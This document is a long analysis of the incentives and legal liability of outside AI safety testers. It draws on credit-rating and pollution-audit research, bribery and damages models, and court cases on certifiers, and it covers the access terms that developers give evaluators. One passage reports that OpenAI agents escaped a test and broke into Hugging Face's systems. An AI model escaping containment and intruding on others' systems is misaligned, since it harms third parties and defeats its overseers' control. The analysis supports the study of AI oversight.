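The waste is small here, but free-riding is a more serious problem when investors pay. If investors can read a rating without paying for it, each will wait for another to buy it, and nobody will. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh suggest that photocopying may have pushed the industry towards charging issuers in the 1970s. Free-riding would be worse in AI testing, because people benefit from a published test whether or not they paid for it. A test that only its buyers can read does little for everyone else. An insurer might pay for a private report about a risk it covers, but public reports will probably need money from governments, donors or developers.

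### Competition and slow corrections

In the model, competition between agencies makes ratings worse when the firm chooses the agency. Agencies cut their fees to win business, and the firm picks the fees that leave it the most profit, not the ones that produce the most accurate rating. In the table, the firm gains about $18,000 from competition while the total gain falls by about $32,000. A planner would hire the most accurate agency, so an agency that undercut its rivals would gain nothing. The analysis assumes that the firm orders only one rating, so it leaves out the chance that a second agency catches the first one's errors.

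The same incentives make an agency slow to admit mistakes. Suppose it gives a project a high rating, the project fails, and the agency must rate it again for a second round of funding. A reward for a downgrade would encourage the agency to look carefully, but expecting that reward would also give it less to lose from getting the original rating wrong. The best contract balances these effects by paying too little for a downgrade, so the agency puts too little work into the second rating and often keeps the high one. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh stress that this delay occurs even under the best available contract.

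A tester that passed a model would face this conflict if the developer asked it to re-examine the model after an incident. Hiring a different tester for the second examination should help, because the reward for exposing the first tester's error would then go to a tester that didn't make it.

Ratings also get worse for unfamiliar products. If a security is harder to evaluate than the agency expected when it set its fees, and the agency can lie, the agency does no work and gives every such security the same rating. If the agency expects the difficulty, fees adjust, but ratings are still less accurate under the best contract. New AI models often have abilities that earlier tests didn't cover, so a fee agreed before the tester has seen the model could create the same problem.

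### The evidence from credit ratings

Kashyap and Kovrijnykh rely on data from other researchers, including Jiang and colleagues, who studied a change in who paid Standard & Poor's (S&P) for ratings. From 1971 to June 1974, S&P charged investors while its rival Moody's charged issuers, and Moody's gave systematically higher ratings. S&P then began to charge issuers too, and over the next three years its ratings essentially matched those of Moody's.

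This is good evidence that the payer matters, but weaker evidence that effort is the reason. An agency could also give generous ratings to please its clients. In the basic model, where effort helps equally with good and bad projects, less effort produces more high ratings only if fewer than half of projects are good. Charging issuers reduces effort only if the average project is worth funding. In the numerical example, both conditions hold only when between 43 and 50 per cent of projects are good. The range is wider if effort mainly helps the agency spot bad projects.

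The evidence on competition fits the effort explanation better. Fitch, a third agency, grew through a merger in 1997 and several later acquisitions, and by 2007 it rated about a quarter of the bonds in a typical industry. Becker and Milbourn found that ratings were generally higher and predicted defaults less well in industries where Fitch had gained more business than in those where it had gained less. If agencies had raised every rating by the same amount, the ratings would still have ranked borrowers by risk just as well.

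Several of the model's assumptions suit AI testing. Effort is hard to observe, many testers have few assets, and a tester that wants repeat business may compete on price. But the firm in the model knows no more about its project than anyone else, whereas a developer usually knows more about its AI model than the tester. The model also leaves out *rating shopping*, in which a firm orders several ratings and publishes only the best. Investors in the model lose their own money if they trust a bad rating, so they discount ratings from an agency with little reason to work. But people an AI model might harm often can't protect themselves by refusing to deal with its developer.

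### A randomised experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, that tested the effects of changing who hired and paid auditors. Gujarat had required certain polluting plants to commission a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions.

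The regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, but everyone involved agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The sample consisted of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and combined four changes:

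- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

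Late in the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as meeting the limit.

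The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the new system.

Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

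Because every plant in the new system got all the changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from central payment and how much from random assignment, back-checks or higher pay. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, it can look for a lenient one even when payment is central. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a bribe on top of the higher fee.

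The timing of the changes gives some evidence about their separate effects. Auditors reported more pollution under the new system from the start, before their pay depended on accuracy, though they knew about the back-checks and may have feared losing future work. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution they reported rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so something else that changed that season could explain the rise.

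An AI version would lack some of the conditions that helped in Gujarat. Engineers there could check a pollution reading by repeating it with the same standard equipment, whereas a second AI tester may miss the same danger as the first. The regulator also had real power, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign at random, while only a handful of organisations can examine the most advanced AI models.

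### What it costs to outbid a bribe

Inventing a number let the auditors in Gujarat save money on measurements and please the client. A tester might instead do all the work, find a dangerous flaw and agree to hide it. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this kind of collusion in 1986, in a model where an owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker and the worker can pay the supervisor to keep quiet.

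Suppose a regulator pays the tester *R* for a finding and nothing for a pass. A pass is worth *B* more to the developer than a finding, so the developer will offer up to *B* for one. If the tester hides the flaw, someone exposes it with probability *d*, and the tester then loses *L*. The tester will refuse any bribe the developer is willing to pay if:

*R* + *dL* ≥ *B*

If the regulator can impose a penalty of any size, it can raise *L* until this holds without increasing the reward. If the tester has nothing to lose, *L* is zero and the reward has to match the full value of a pass. In the running example, the tester already needs a reward of about $714,000 to do the work, which is enough to outweigh small bribes but not large ones.

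| Value of a pass to the developer | Reward needed for a finding | Expected pay for careful, honest work |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $714,000 | $114,000 |
| $2 million | $2 million | $320,000 |
| $50 million | $50 million | $8 million |

Back-checks reduce the reward needed if the tester has something to lose. Suppose the regulator re-tests one pass in five and the second team catches 80 per cent of hidden flaws, so *d* is 0.16. If exposure would cost the tester $5 million in assets and future business, a reward of $1.2 million is enough to offset a $2 million bribe. A penalty of $12.5 million would offset it with no reward at all. But the regulator may be unable to tell a flaw the tester hid from one it honestly missed, and even a careful tester will ask for higher pay to cover the risk of a penalty.

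The prospect of future business can deter a tester from taking bribes if the regulator awards that business, but it can encourage bribery if the developer does. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh cite a related result by Strausz (2005) that honest certification is easier to sustain when one certifier does all of it, because a certifier with more future income at stake would need a larger bribe. This is a reason to be cautious about having many small testers compete for a developer's contracts.

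A developer can bribe a tester with more access or another contract instead of cash. The developer may give up little by granting access, and that access may be very valuable to a tester whose work depends on it.

A developer has no reason to bribe a tester to hide a flaw from the developer itself. The danger arises when regulators, customers or the public also rely on the report. Having the developer pay the tester is therefore much less troubling for a private bug hunt than for a published judgement that a model is safe.

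### Who pays AI testers

Some of the best-known AI testers refuse developers' money. METR gets most of its income from donations and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. METR's *Featured Research* adds that it takes no compensation for assessing the risks of AI models. However, the companies give it extensive free access to their models for its tests and other research.

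Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside tester that works inside the company. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they examine.

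According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic expects its evaluators to be independent, for example by not owning its shares or receiving funding from it. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that standard, unless funding excludes fees for services.

Refusing money doesn't make a tester fully independent, because the developer still controls access. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledged that any of the four participating companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) could have withdrawn without the public knowing. It said its need for good working relationships influenced its decision to allow this and made it more reluctant to challenge redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

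METR has still criticised a company that gives it access. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Its objections included the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. A tester can therefore depend on a company's cooperation and still publish a negative judgement, though we can't know from one review whether METR softened or withheld other criticisms.

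### Access, publication and the White House accord

Demand for outside testers grew quickly in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon endorsed the idea. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR reports that they promised to monitor their systems and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that the plans did not specify how to fund evaluators, how much access to give them or whom they should report to.

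Anthropic has since set out some terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers that the company is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |

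SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

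These terms give METR more freedom than a tester that needs permission to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But Anthropic chooses its evaluators and decides which tier each one gets. A tester that wants a higher tier has a reason not to offend the company, even if the company doesn't pay it.

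Testers also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which could help if employees trusted that the interviews would stay private.

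### The case for letting developers pay

Testers need money, which developers have. Elizabeth Barnes of METR explains that it has to compete with AI companies on pay because it hires people who could otherwise work for them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model. Donations may not grow as fast as the number of models that need testing, and donors have interests of their own. In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, higher profits for the agency produce more effort, which is another reason to worry about poorly paid testers.

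Testing can also start sooner when the developer pays for it. A company with a release planned for next month can hire a tester immediately, while a charity may have to wait for a grant and a government for a budget. The developer also knows which systems need attention and can fix flaws as the tester reports them.

The argument about access is weaker, because METR takes no payment for its assessments and has the highest level of access that Anthropic offers. Public funding doesn't guarantee access. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported in August 2024 that the institute would get access to major new models before and after release, but under agreements the companies had signed voluntarily.

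Developers could fund testing without choosing the tester by paying a levy into a central fund. A regulator would select the testers, set their fees, pay them from the fund and arrange back-checks. This would copy most of the Gujarat system, although there the researchers raised the money themselves. It would stop developers from shopping for a lenient tester and avoid the free-riding that arises when the beneficiaries pay. However, it would be slower than a private contract, and the regulator would need enough expertise to judge the testers. With so few qualified organisations, the regulator might also have to assign the same one to a developer repeatedly.

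A central fund would not give testers access unless developers had to cooperate. METR examined models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Qwen without their involvement, but outsiders can't do this with models that developers keep private. Buck Shlegeris considers whether testers should give bad scores to developers that refuse access. If testers make their best guess instead, a developer with something to hide benefits from keeping them out. But harsh scores can damage a tester's credibility. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated AI companies on safety, gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible.

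## What can a tester be made to pay if it misses a danger or causes harm?

A contract can make a tester pay only what it agreed to put at stake, but a court can order it to pay more and award the money to people outside the contract. Legal liability can therefore make a tester pay even if its contract includes no fines, provided that someone sues and wins, and the tester has money to collect.

### Damages as a fine

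In the running example, suppose the tester receives a flat fee and must pay damages after every miss. Careful work lowers the chance of a miss from 0.18 to 0.04, so damages of about $714,000 are enough to make careful work worthwhile for the tester. A careful tester still misses some flaws and pays about $29,000 in damages on average, so its fee has to be about $129,000. This is the same as the earlier contract that fined the tester for misses, except that the fine now goes to the victims.

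A rule that makes the tester pay for every miss, however carefully it worked, is called *strict liability*. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if a court decides that it took too little care. Let *s* be the chance that a careless tester has to pay after a miss, and *t* the chance that a careful one does. To make careful work worthwhile, the damages must satisfy:

damages ≥ $100,000 / (0.18*s* − 0.04*t*)

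| Rule | *s* | *t* | Damages needed | Careful tester's expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 100% | 100% | $714,000 | $29,000 |
| Negligence, and the court never errs | 100% | 0% | $556,000 | $0 |
| Negligence, and the court sometimes errs | 70% | 30% | $877,000 | $11,000 |
| Negligence, and the court guesses | 50% | 50% | $1.43 million | $29,000 |
| As in the third row, but one victim in ten sues | 7% | 3% | $8.77 million | $11,000 |

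A court that always recognises careful work can deter carelessness with smaller damages than strict liability needs, because only careless testers would have to pay them. Even a court that guessed whether a tester had been careful would deter some carelessness, since careless testers miss more dangers and so would be held liable more often. The last row is probably the most realistic for AI, where victims may never trace the harm to a particular model, let alone to its tester.

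Damages far smaller than the harm can still deter carelessness. If a miss does $50 million of harm, damages of $714,000 are enough under strict liability, provided the tester has that much to lose. A tester that can lose at most $300,000 saves only $42,000 in expected damages by working carefully, which is less than half of what the careful work costs.

A small tester's assets can still be useful alongside other incentives. Suppose the commissioning party pays about $643,000 for a finding and nothing for a pass, and a court takes about $71,000 from the tester after a miss. The tester will do the work for an average net pay of exactly $100,000, so this modest liability removes all of its rent. Under a forfeitable fee, each dollar a court can take saves the commissioning party a dollar of expected pay. Assets of $300,000 would cut the expected pay needed for careful work from about $686,000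 to $386,000.

The developer and the tester can also weaken liability by contract. If they cap the tester's liability to the developer at its fee of $150,000, careful work saves the tester only $21,000 in expected damages to the developer. The cap doesn't limit claims by other people, so the tester may also ask for an *indemnity*, a promise that the developer will pay any damages the tester owes them. A full indemnity returns the tester to a flat fee, but it gives the developer a reason to pick a careful tester if the developer has enough money to keep the promise.

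### Who may sue

US courts disagree about who may sue a negligent auditor. *Watching the Watchdog* (Shore 2000) groups their rules into three standards. The narrowest allows suits by the client and sometimes by an outsider the auditor knew its work was meant to benefit. The middle one covers a limited group that the auditor knows its client will show the accounts to. The broadest covers anyone whose reliance on the audit was foreseeable. Shore would let all investors sue if they were harmed by reasonably relying on a negligent audit. He argues that this wouldn't expose auditors to endless claims, because only a limited number of people could sue over an audit, and only for a limited time.

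These rules fit people who read a report and act on it. If a novice makes a pathogen with an AI model's help, the people it infects have probably never heard of the tester. A customer who bought the model because of the report would have a better claim than an infected person under any of the three standards. Shore's reassurance about the number of claimants is also weaker for a model with millions of users.

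### What a wealthy tester's fee pays for

Liability also changes what the buyer of an audit gets. In *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth*, Dye (1993) models a market in which the audit fee reflects both the information in the audit and the value of a claim on the auditor's wealth, which investors can use if the audit was substandard. Dye describes this claim as an option because it is worth something only in some circumstances and its holder never has to pay anything.

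Under strict liability in the running example, a careful tester expects to pay damages equal to 4 per cent of whatever it can pay, up to the harm done. Suppose a miss does $50 million of harm. A careful tester with $20 million expects to pay $800,000 in damages, so it has to charge at least $900,000. A tester with only $300,000 would have to charge at least $112,000 for careful work, but it would do better with a desk check. It would then expect to pay $54,000 in damages, so it would accept any fee above that.

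A developer choosing by price would hire the poorer tester and get a desk check. The right to collect damages from the wealthier tester might seem worth the extra money to a developer that would suffer the harm itself. But if strangers would suffer it, the developer would be paying extra to cover other people's losses.

A wealthy firm can also shield its wealth from liability. In *Incorporation and the Audit Market*, Dye (1995) models auditors who can limit their liability by forming companies. He predicts that the wealthiest auditors will incorporate, take wealth out of their companies and earn higher profits, while the least wealthy will leave the market or earn less than before. A plausible reason is that the least wealthy could charge less because they had little to lose, and incorporation gives their rivals the same advantage.

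An AI tester's large parent company may offer little protection if a thinly funded subsidiary signs the report. A client relying on liability should therefore look at the assets of the company that signs, and check that its owners can't withdraw them before a missed danger is discovered.

### What happened when auditors became less exposed

The effects of such a change can be partly seen in accounting. HKICPA, Hong Kong's accountancy institute, describes traditional partnership rules under which a successful claimant could draw first on the auditors' insurance, then on the firm's assets and finally on the partners' personal wealth. A limited liability partnership (LLP) protects the personal wealth of partners who weren't involved. The UK began to allow LLPs after large accounting firms threatened to move their operations offshore.

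Lennox and Li, in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* (2012), used data from company reports to study UK audit firms that became limited liability partnerships (LLPs). Larger firms and those more exposed to lawsuits were more likely to become LLPs. They found no evidence that firms did worse audits, charged less or lost market share afterwards, but the firms' mix of clients shifted significantly towards riskier, publicly traded companies.

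If the threat to partners' homes and savings had kept audits careful, quality should have fallen. But the firms still had insurance, business assets and reputations to lose. Accountancy Age's *The value of limited protection* points out that a partner who was personally negligent could also remain liable to the client. So the study tests the removal of one risk from firms that still faced several others, a much smaller change than giving a tester complete immunity. The firms also chose when to switch, so other changes in their business could have hidden an effect.

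The shift in clients may be the more useful result for AI, because auditors with better protection from liability seem to have been more willing to take on work that could get them sued. The models that most need outside testing are also the most likely to get a tester sued, so some protection could lead to more testing of those models.

Evidence from other countries suggests a larger role for liability. *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards* (Rothenberg, 2016) cites a 1999 study by Lennox, which found that legal liability gives larger audit firms stronger incentives than reputation does. Two other studies also found that liability had the stronger effect. Yet auditors can suffer badly even without liability. In Japan, which had virtually no auditor liability, the PricewaterhouseCoopers affiliate ChuoAoyama lost a quarter of its clients after an audit failure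 at Kanebo, a cosmetics and textiles company.

Rothenberg's own model shows how adding liability to reputation could make audits worse. The auditor's chance of catching a misstatement is its effort *a* plus its ability *α*, which nobody knows. After a failure, clients lower their estimate of its ability. With an initial estimate of *α*₀, Rothenberg's assumptions imply a fall of:

Var(*α*) / (1 − *a* − *α*₀)

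Suppose a tester's ability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If clients expect effort *a* of 0.4, a failure lowers their estimate of the tester's ability from 0.30 to about 0.17. If they expect effort of only 0.1, the estimate falls to about 0.23, because they blame the failure more on low effort.

Damages for negligence let an auditor deliberately fall below the legal standard, save on work and occasionally pay. Rothenberg finds that if the damages are small enough, the auditor will do this, and its audits will be worse than if it had only its reputation to worry about. Larger damages make it comply. But if the standard is lax, an auditor that complies was already doing more than the law required, so the damages add nothing. AI testing doesn't yet have clear standards, which is a reason to doubt that moderate damages for negligence would always help. In the running example, the tester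 has no reputation to lose, so liability can only improve its incentives.

### Two certifiers in court

Courts in Europe have spent years deciding what safety certifiers owe people they never dealt with. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial gel that did not meet health standards. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the implants for the European market, and PIP sold them in more than 60 countries.

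PIP went bankrupt when the fraud came out. Its insurance covered at most €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*, a French legal analysis. The women and their lawyers then looked for someone else who could pay.

A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland and its French sister company liable in 2013 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). An appeal court reversed this in 2015 and told about 1,700 women to return their compensation. AP reported in 2018 that France's highest court had overturned that decision and ordered a new trial.

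The clearest evidence against the certifier, TÜV, was in PIP's records, which showed that PIP had bought too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made. In a separate ruling in February 2021, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence said TÜV should have noticed this. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, or about €40 million in total. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that the Paris court also held TÜV liable that May, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010.

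TÜV's lawyer objected that the Paris ruling contradicted a 2017 judgment of the EU's highest court and a then-recent decision in Versailles (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Implants mammaires, le certificateur TUV reconnu coupable*, 2021). France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, nevertheless confirmed in May 2023 that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. It held that once there are signs that a device breaks the rules, the certifier must inspect the devices, examine the manufacturer's purchase records or visit without warning (Cour de cassation, 2023).

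A court can apply this negligence standard because purchase records remain available years later. An AI tester that ignored a suspicious log file could face a similar argument. If the tester instead failed to think of a clever attack, a court would have no comparable record to examine.

Compensation has come slowly. In February 2023, the Aix court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). On 29 January 2026, the Toulon court set final compensation for 371 women, nearly all of them British, at between €6,000 and €47,000 each. Their lawyer, quoted by EFE, expects a series of similar decisions over the next two years.

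The scandal broke in 2010, so these women waited about 16 years. A tester that discounts the future at 5 per cent a year would value damages due in 16 years at less than half their face value. In the running example, the damages needed would rise from $714,000 to about $1.56 million, even if the tester were sure it would still exist to pay them.

The second case is still before a Munich court. On 25 January 2019, a mining dam owned by the Brazilian company Vale collapsed near the town of Brumadinho and killed about 270 people. A Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a separate German certifier, had declared the dam stable four months earlier. About 1,500 claimants are seeking roughly €600 million from TÜV SÜD.

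The claimants argue that without the certificate, Vale would have restricted the mine or evacuated people. According to Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), a statement by their lawyers, the court is following German procedure but applying Brazilian law. In December 2026 the court began hearing engineers as witnesses. dpa-AFX's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien* reports that the court wants to know what a German engineer knew about the dam, and that the case will probably run into next year at least.

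Employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD have been on trial in Brazil on criminal charges since February, but Munich prosecutors have not decided whether to charge anyone, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a December 2026 statement by the campaign group ECCHR. The time limit for a German prosecution may expire in January 2029.

French courts blamed TÜV Rheinland for not looking, whereas the Brumadinho claimants allege that TÜV SÜD certified the dam after its Brazilian staff had raised concerns with the German engineer. TÜV SÜD denies liability and says the certificates complied with Brazilian law at the time. If the allegation is true, TÜV SÜD failed to report a danger it knew about, and more effort on inspection would not have prevented that failure.

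### When the developer shares the fault

TÜV SÜD's lawyers also told the court that the dam's operator, Vale, was responsible for it. Engineering News' *Germany's TÜV Süd 'shirking responsibility' over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears* notes that Vale had agreed to pay €6 billion in damages. An AI tester would have a similar defence, because the developer builds the model, decides to release it and controls what the tester can see.

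How a court divides the damages depends on the legal system. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect the whole amount from any party at fault. In an example from ICAEW, which represents chartered accountants in England and Wales, a court finds an employee 80 per cent responsible for a fraud, and a software company and the auditors 10 per cent each. If the employee has few assets and the software company has closed, the auditors pay everything. Under *proportionate liability*, they would pay only their 10 per cent.

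Suppose a missed danger does $50 million of harm, the tester is 10 per cent responsible and the developer can't pay. A tester with $100 million would owe $50 million under joint liability and $5 million under proportionate liability. A tester with $300,000 would lose all of it under either rule. Joint liability therefore gives small testers no additional incentive, and it discourages the large ones that can pay damages.

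Poor access makes a fair division harder. Shore sets out the accounting profession's formula for the risk that an audit overlooks a serious error:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

In a financial audit, inherent risk is how prone the accounts are to error, control risk is the chance that the client's own checks miss an error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it too. The auditor directly controls only detection risk. In AI testing, the developer also influences detection risk, because it can limit the tester's time, tools and information.

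Suppose the developer gives the tester poor access, so that careful work finds only 30 per cent of flaws instead of 80, while a desk check still finds 10 per cent. Careful work then lowers the chance of a miss only from 0.18 to 0.14, and the damages needed under strict liability rise from $714,000 to $2.5 million. The tester would pay $350,000 on average despite doing everything it could, and much of that would be due to the developer's decision to limit access.

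A contract could deal with this by requiring a record of every request for access and every refusal, and by making the developer pay for misses that the refused access would have prevented. But the parties would still have to argue about what a tester would have found in documents it never saw. A careless tester could also ask for something it knows the developer will refuse, to have an excuse later.

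Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which offer another basis for dividing fault. An auditor relies heavily on information from the company at the lower levels and can rule out serious deception only at the highest. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. A court could hold a tester responsible only for what its level of access allowed it to check, and leave the developer responsible for anything the developer concealed. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and want the conclusion to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. This would protect a tester whose client changed the model after the test.

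### Harm done by the test itself

A test can also harm people outside the contract. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. An outside tester that runs similar experiments could cause similar harm, and would then face a claim for causing that harm rather than for missing a danger.

Liability for accidents discourages careful testing, whereas liability for misses encourages it. Suppose careful testing has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders $5 million, while reading documents at a desk has no chance of letting a dangerous agent loose. If the tester has to pay for accidents, the expected cost of careful testing rises from $100,000 to $150,000, and the reward for a finding has to rise from $714,000 to about $1.07 million. Otherwise the tester will choose the desk check, which is safe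 but uninformative.

Whoever decides whether the test is worth running should count the extra $50,000 as part of its cost. Making a tester with $300,000 liable for it would achieve little, because that tester expects to lose only $3,000 and has little reason to spend money on containing the model. A developer that provides the computers and network controls is usually better placed to prevent an escape, which is a good reason to make it pay. But a tester that disables those controls or ignores their limits should bear as much of the loss as it can.

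### Proposals for AI testers

Brundage and colleagues recommend *safe harbors*, rules that protect good-faith safety researchers and auditors from legal action. Auditors would qualify only if they followed established best practice, and the protection should not create a "liability gap". They also call for an accreditation programme and a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Losing accreditation could penalize a tester that cannot pay damages, if it expects to profit from future work.

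Best practice is hard to define. If it consists of countable steps, such as a minimum number of days or a set of published questions, a tester can complete them all without thinking hard and still qualify for protection. But if it requires good judgement, testers won't know in advance whether they are protected. And if the law protects both the tester and the developer when an experiment escapes, the company it damages can't recover its losses from either, which is the gap that Brundage and colleagues want to avoid.

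*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) considers an approach proposed in finance, strict liability up to a cap, and concludes that it isn't suitable for AI. The proposal applies to gatekeepers, outsiders such as auditors and rating agencies who can stop misconduct by refusing to approve it. Its supporters' main example is the failure of rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Other legal scholars think negligence rules and public supervision are enough to discipline gatekeepers. Langenbucher would rather control who may act as a gatekeeper, through accreditation and independence requirements like those the EU applies to product certifiers. She also proposes disclosure of testing methods and, inside the client company, a body like the audit committee that deals with financial auditors.

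These measures apply before any harm occurs, so they don't depend on the gatekeeper's wealth. But they address hidden knowledge and capture better than they address moral hazard, because an accredited, independent firm can still shirk.

A developer whose system is tested may also want protection. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent AI assurance, says that questions of liability are "almost entirely unresolved". One consequence, it says, is that companies using AI can't rely on an outside evaluation as part of a legal defence.

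Allowing that defence could undermine the demand for careful testing. Suppose a developer would have to pay $50 million for any flaw that survives testing. Careful testing lowers the chance of a surviving flaw by 0.14 compared with a desk check, which saves the developer $7 million on average. If a pass gives the developer a complete defence, careful testing saves it nothing, because a pass from a desk check protects it just as well. The law could require proof that the tester worked carefully, but the tester's care is hard to observe.

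### Testers who leave or never say "safe"

Heavy liability may drive testers away. Fathom argues that open-ended liability already discourages testers from entering the market. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that legal protection for independent evaluators would be among the most useful things a law could provide. The European Commission made a similar argument about auditors in 2008. Rothenberg quotes one of its members as saying that unlimited liability and insufficient insurance were keeping new firms out of the market and threatening existing ones.

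TÜV SÜD stopped offering dam safety inspections after Brumadinho, as Insurance Journal (2021) reports. The lawsuit, the criminal allegations and the bad publicity are all possible reasons. Losing a certifier may even be an improvement if its certificates were unreliable, but AI has so few qualified testers that losing one could leave some models without any outside test.

Testers that stay in the market may protect themselves by refusing to pass any model. In the running example, a careful tester that has found nothing still thinks there is a 4.8 per cent chance of a flaw. If it is strictly liable for $50 million and can pay, passing the model costs it about $2.4 million in expected damages. A tester that can issue a warning without proof would avoid that cost by warning about every model. With liability of $714,000, a pass costs it about $34,000, which the fee can cover.

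A ceiling on damages can limit both problems, but it is easy to set too low. In the running example, strict liability works with a ceiling of about 5.6 times the tester's fee ($714,000 divided by $129,000). If only one miss in ten leads to payment, the ceiling has to be about 56 times the fee. Nobody knows that proportion for AI, and a legislature that guessed wrong would either leave testers with little to fear or discourage those with money from testing.

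The case for heavier liability is therefore strongest against a large firm that had good access and ignored evidence in its own files. French courts decided that TÜV Rheinland had done this with PIP's purchase records. The case is much weaker against a small nonprofit that had four days to test a model. Damages would take what little the nonprofit owns without giving it enough reason to work harder, and would leave the people harmed almost entirely uncompensated.

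## What changes when the developer could not pay for the harm either?

A victim who can't recover much from a small tester can turn to the developer, which usually owns far more. But an AI model could do more harm than even a wealthy developer could pay for. The developer then has less reason to look for dangers or fix them.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986) analysed the general case in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). An accident does harm *H*, and the company owns assets *A*. Under strict liability, the company can lose only what it owns, so it chooses *x* to minimise:

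*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*H*, *A*)

The cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*. If *A* is smaller than *H*, the company takes too little care. It also takes on risky activities that wouldn't be worthwhile if it had to pay for all the harm.

Under a negligence rule, the company may take the required care even when its assets are somewhat smaller than the harm, because taking that care means it owes nothing. If its assets are much smaller, it will spend less on care and risk losing those assets.

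### What a test is worth to the developer

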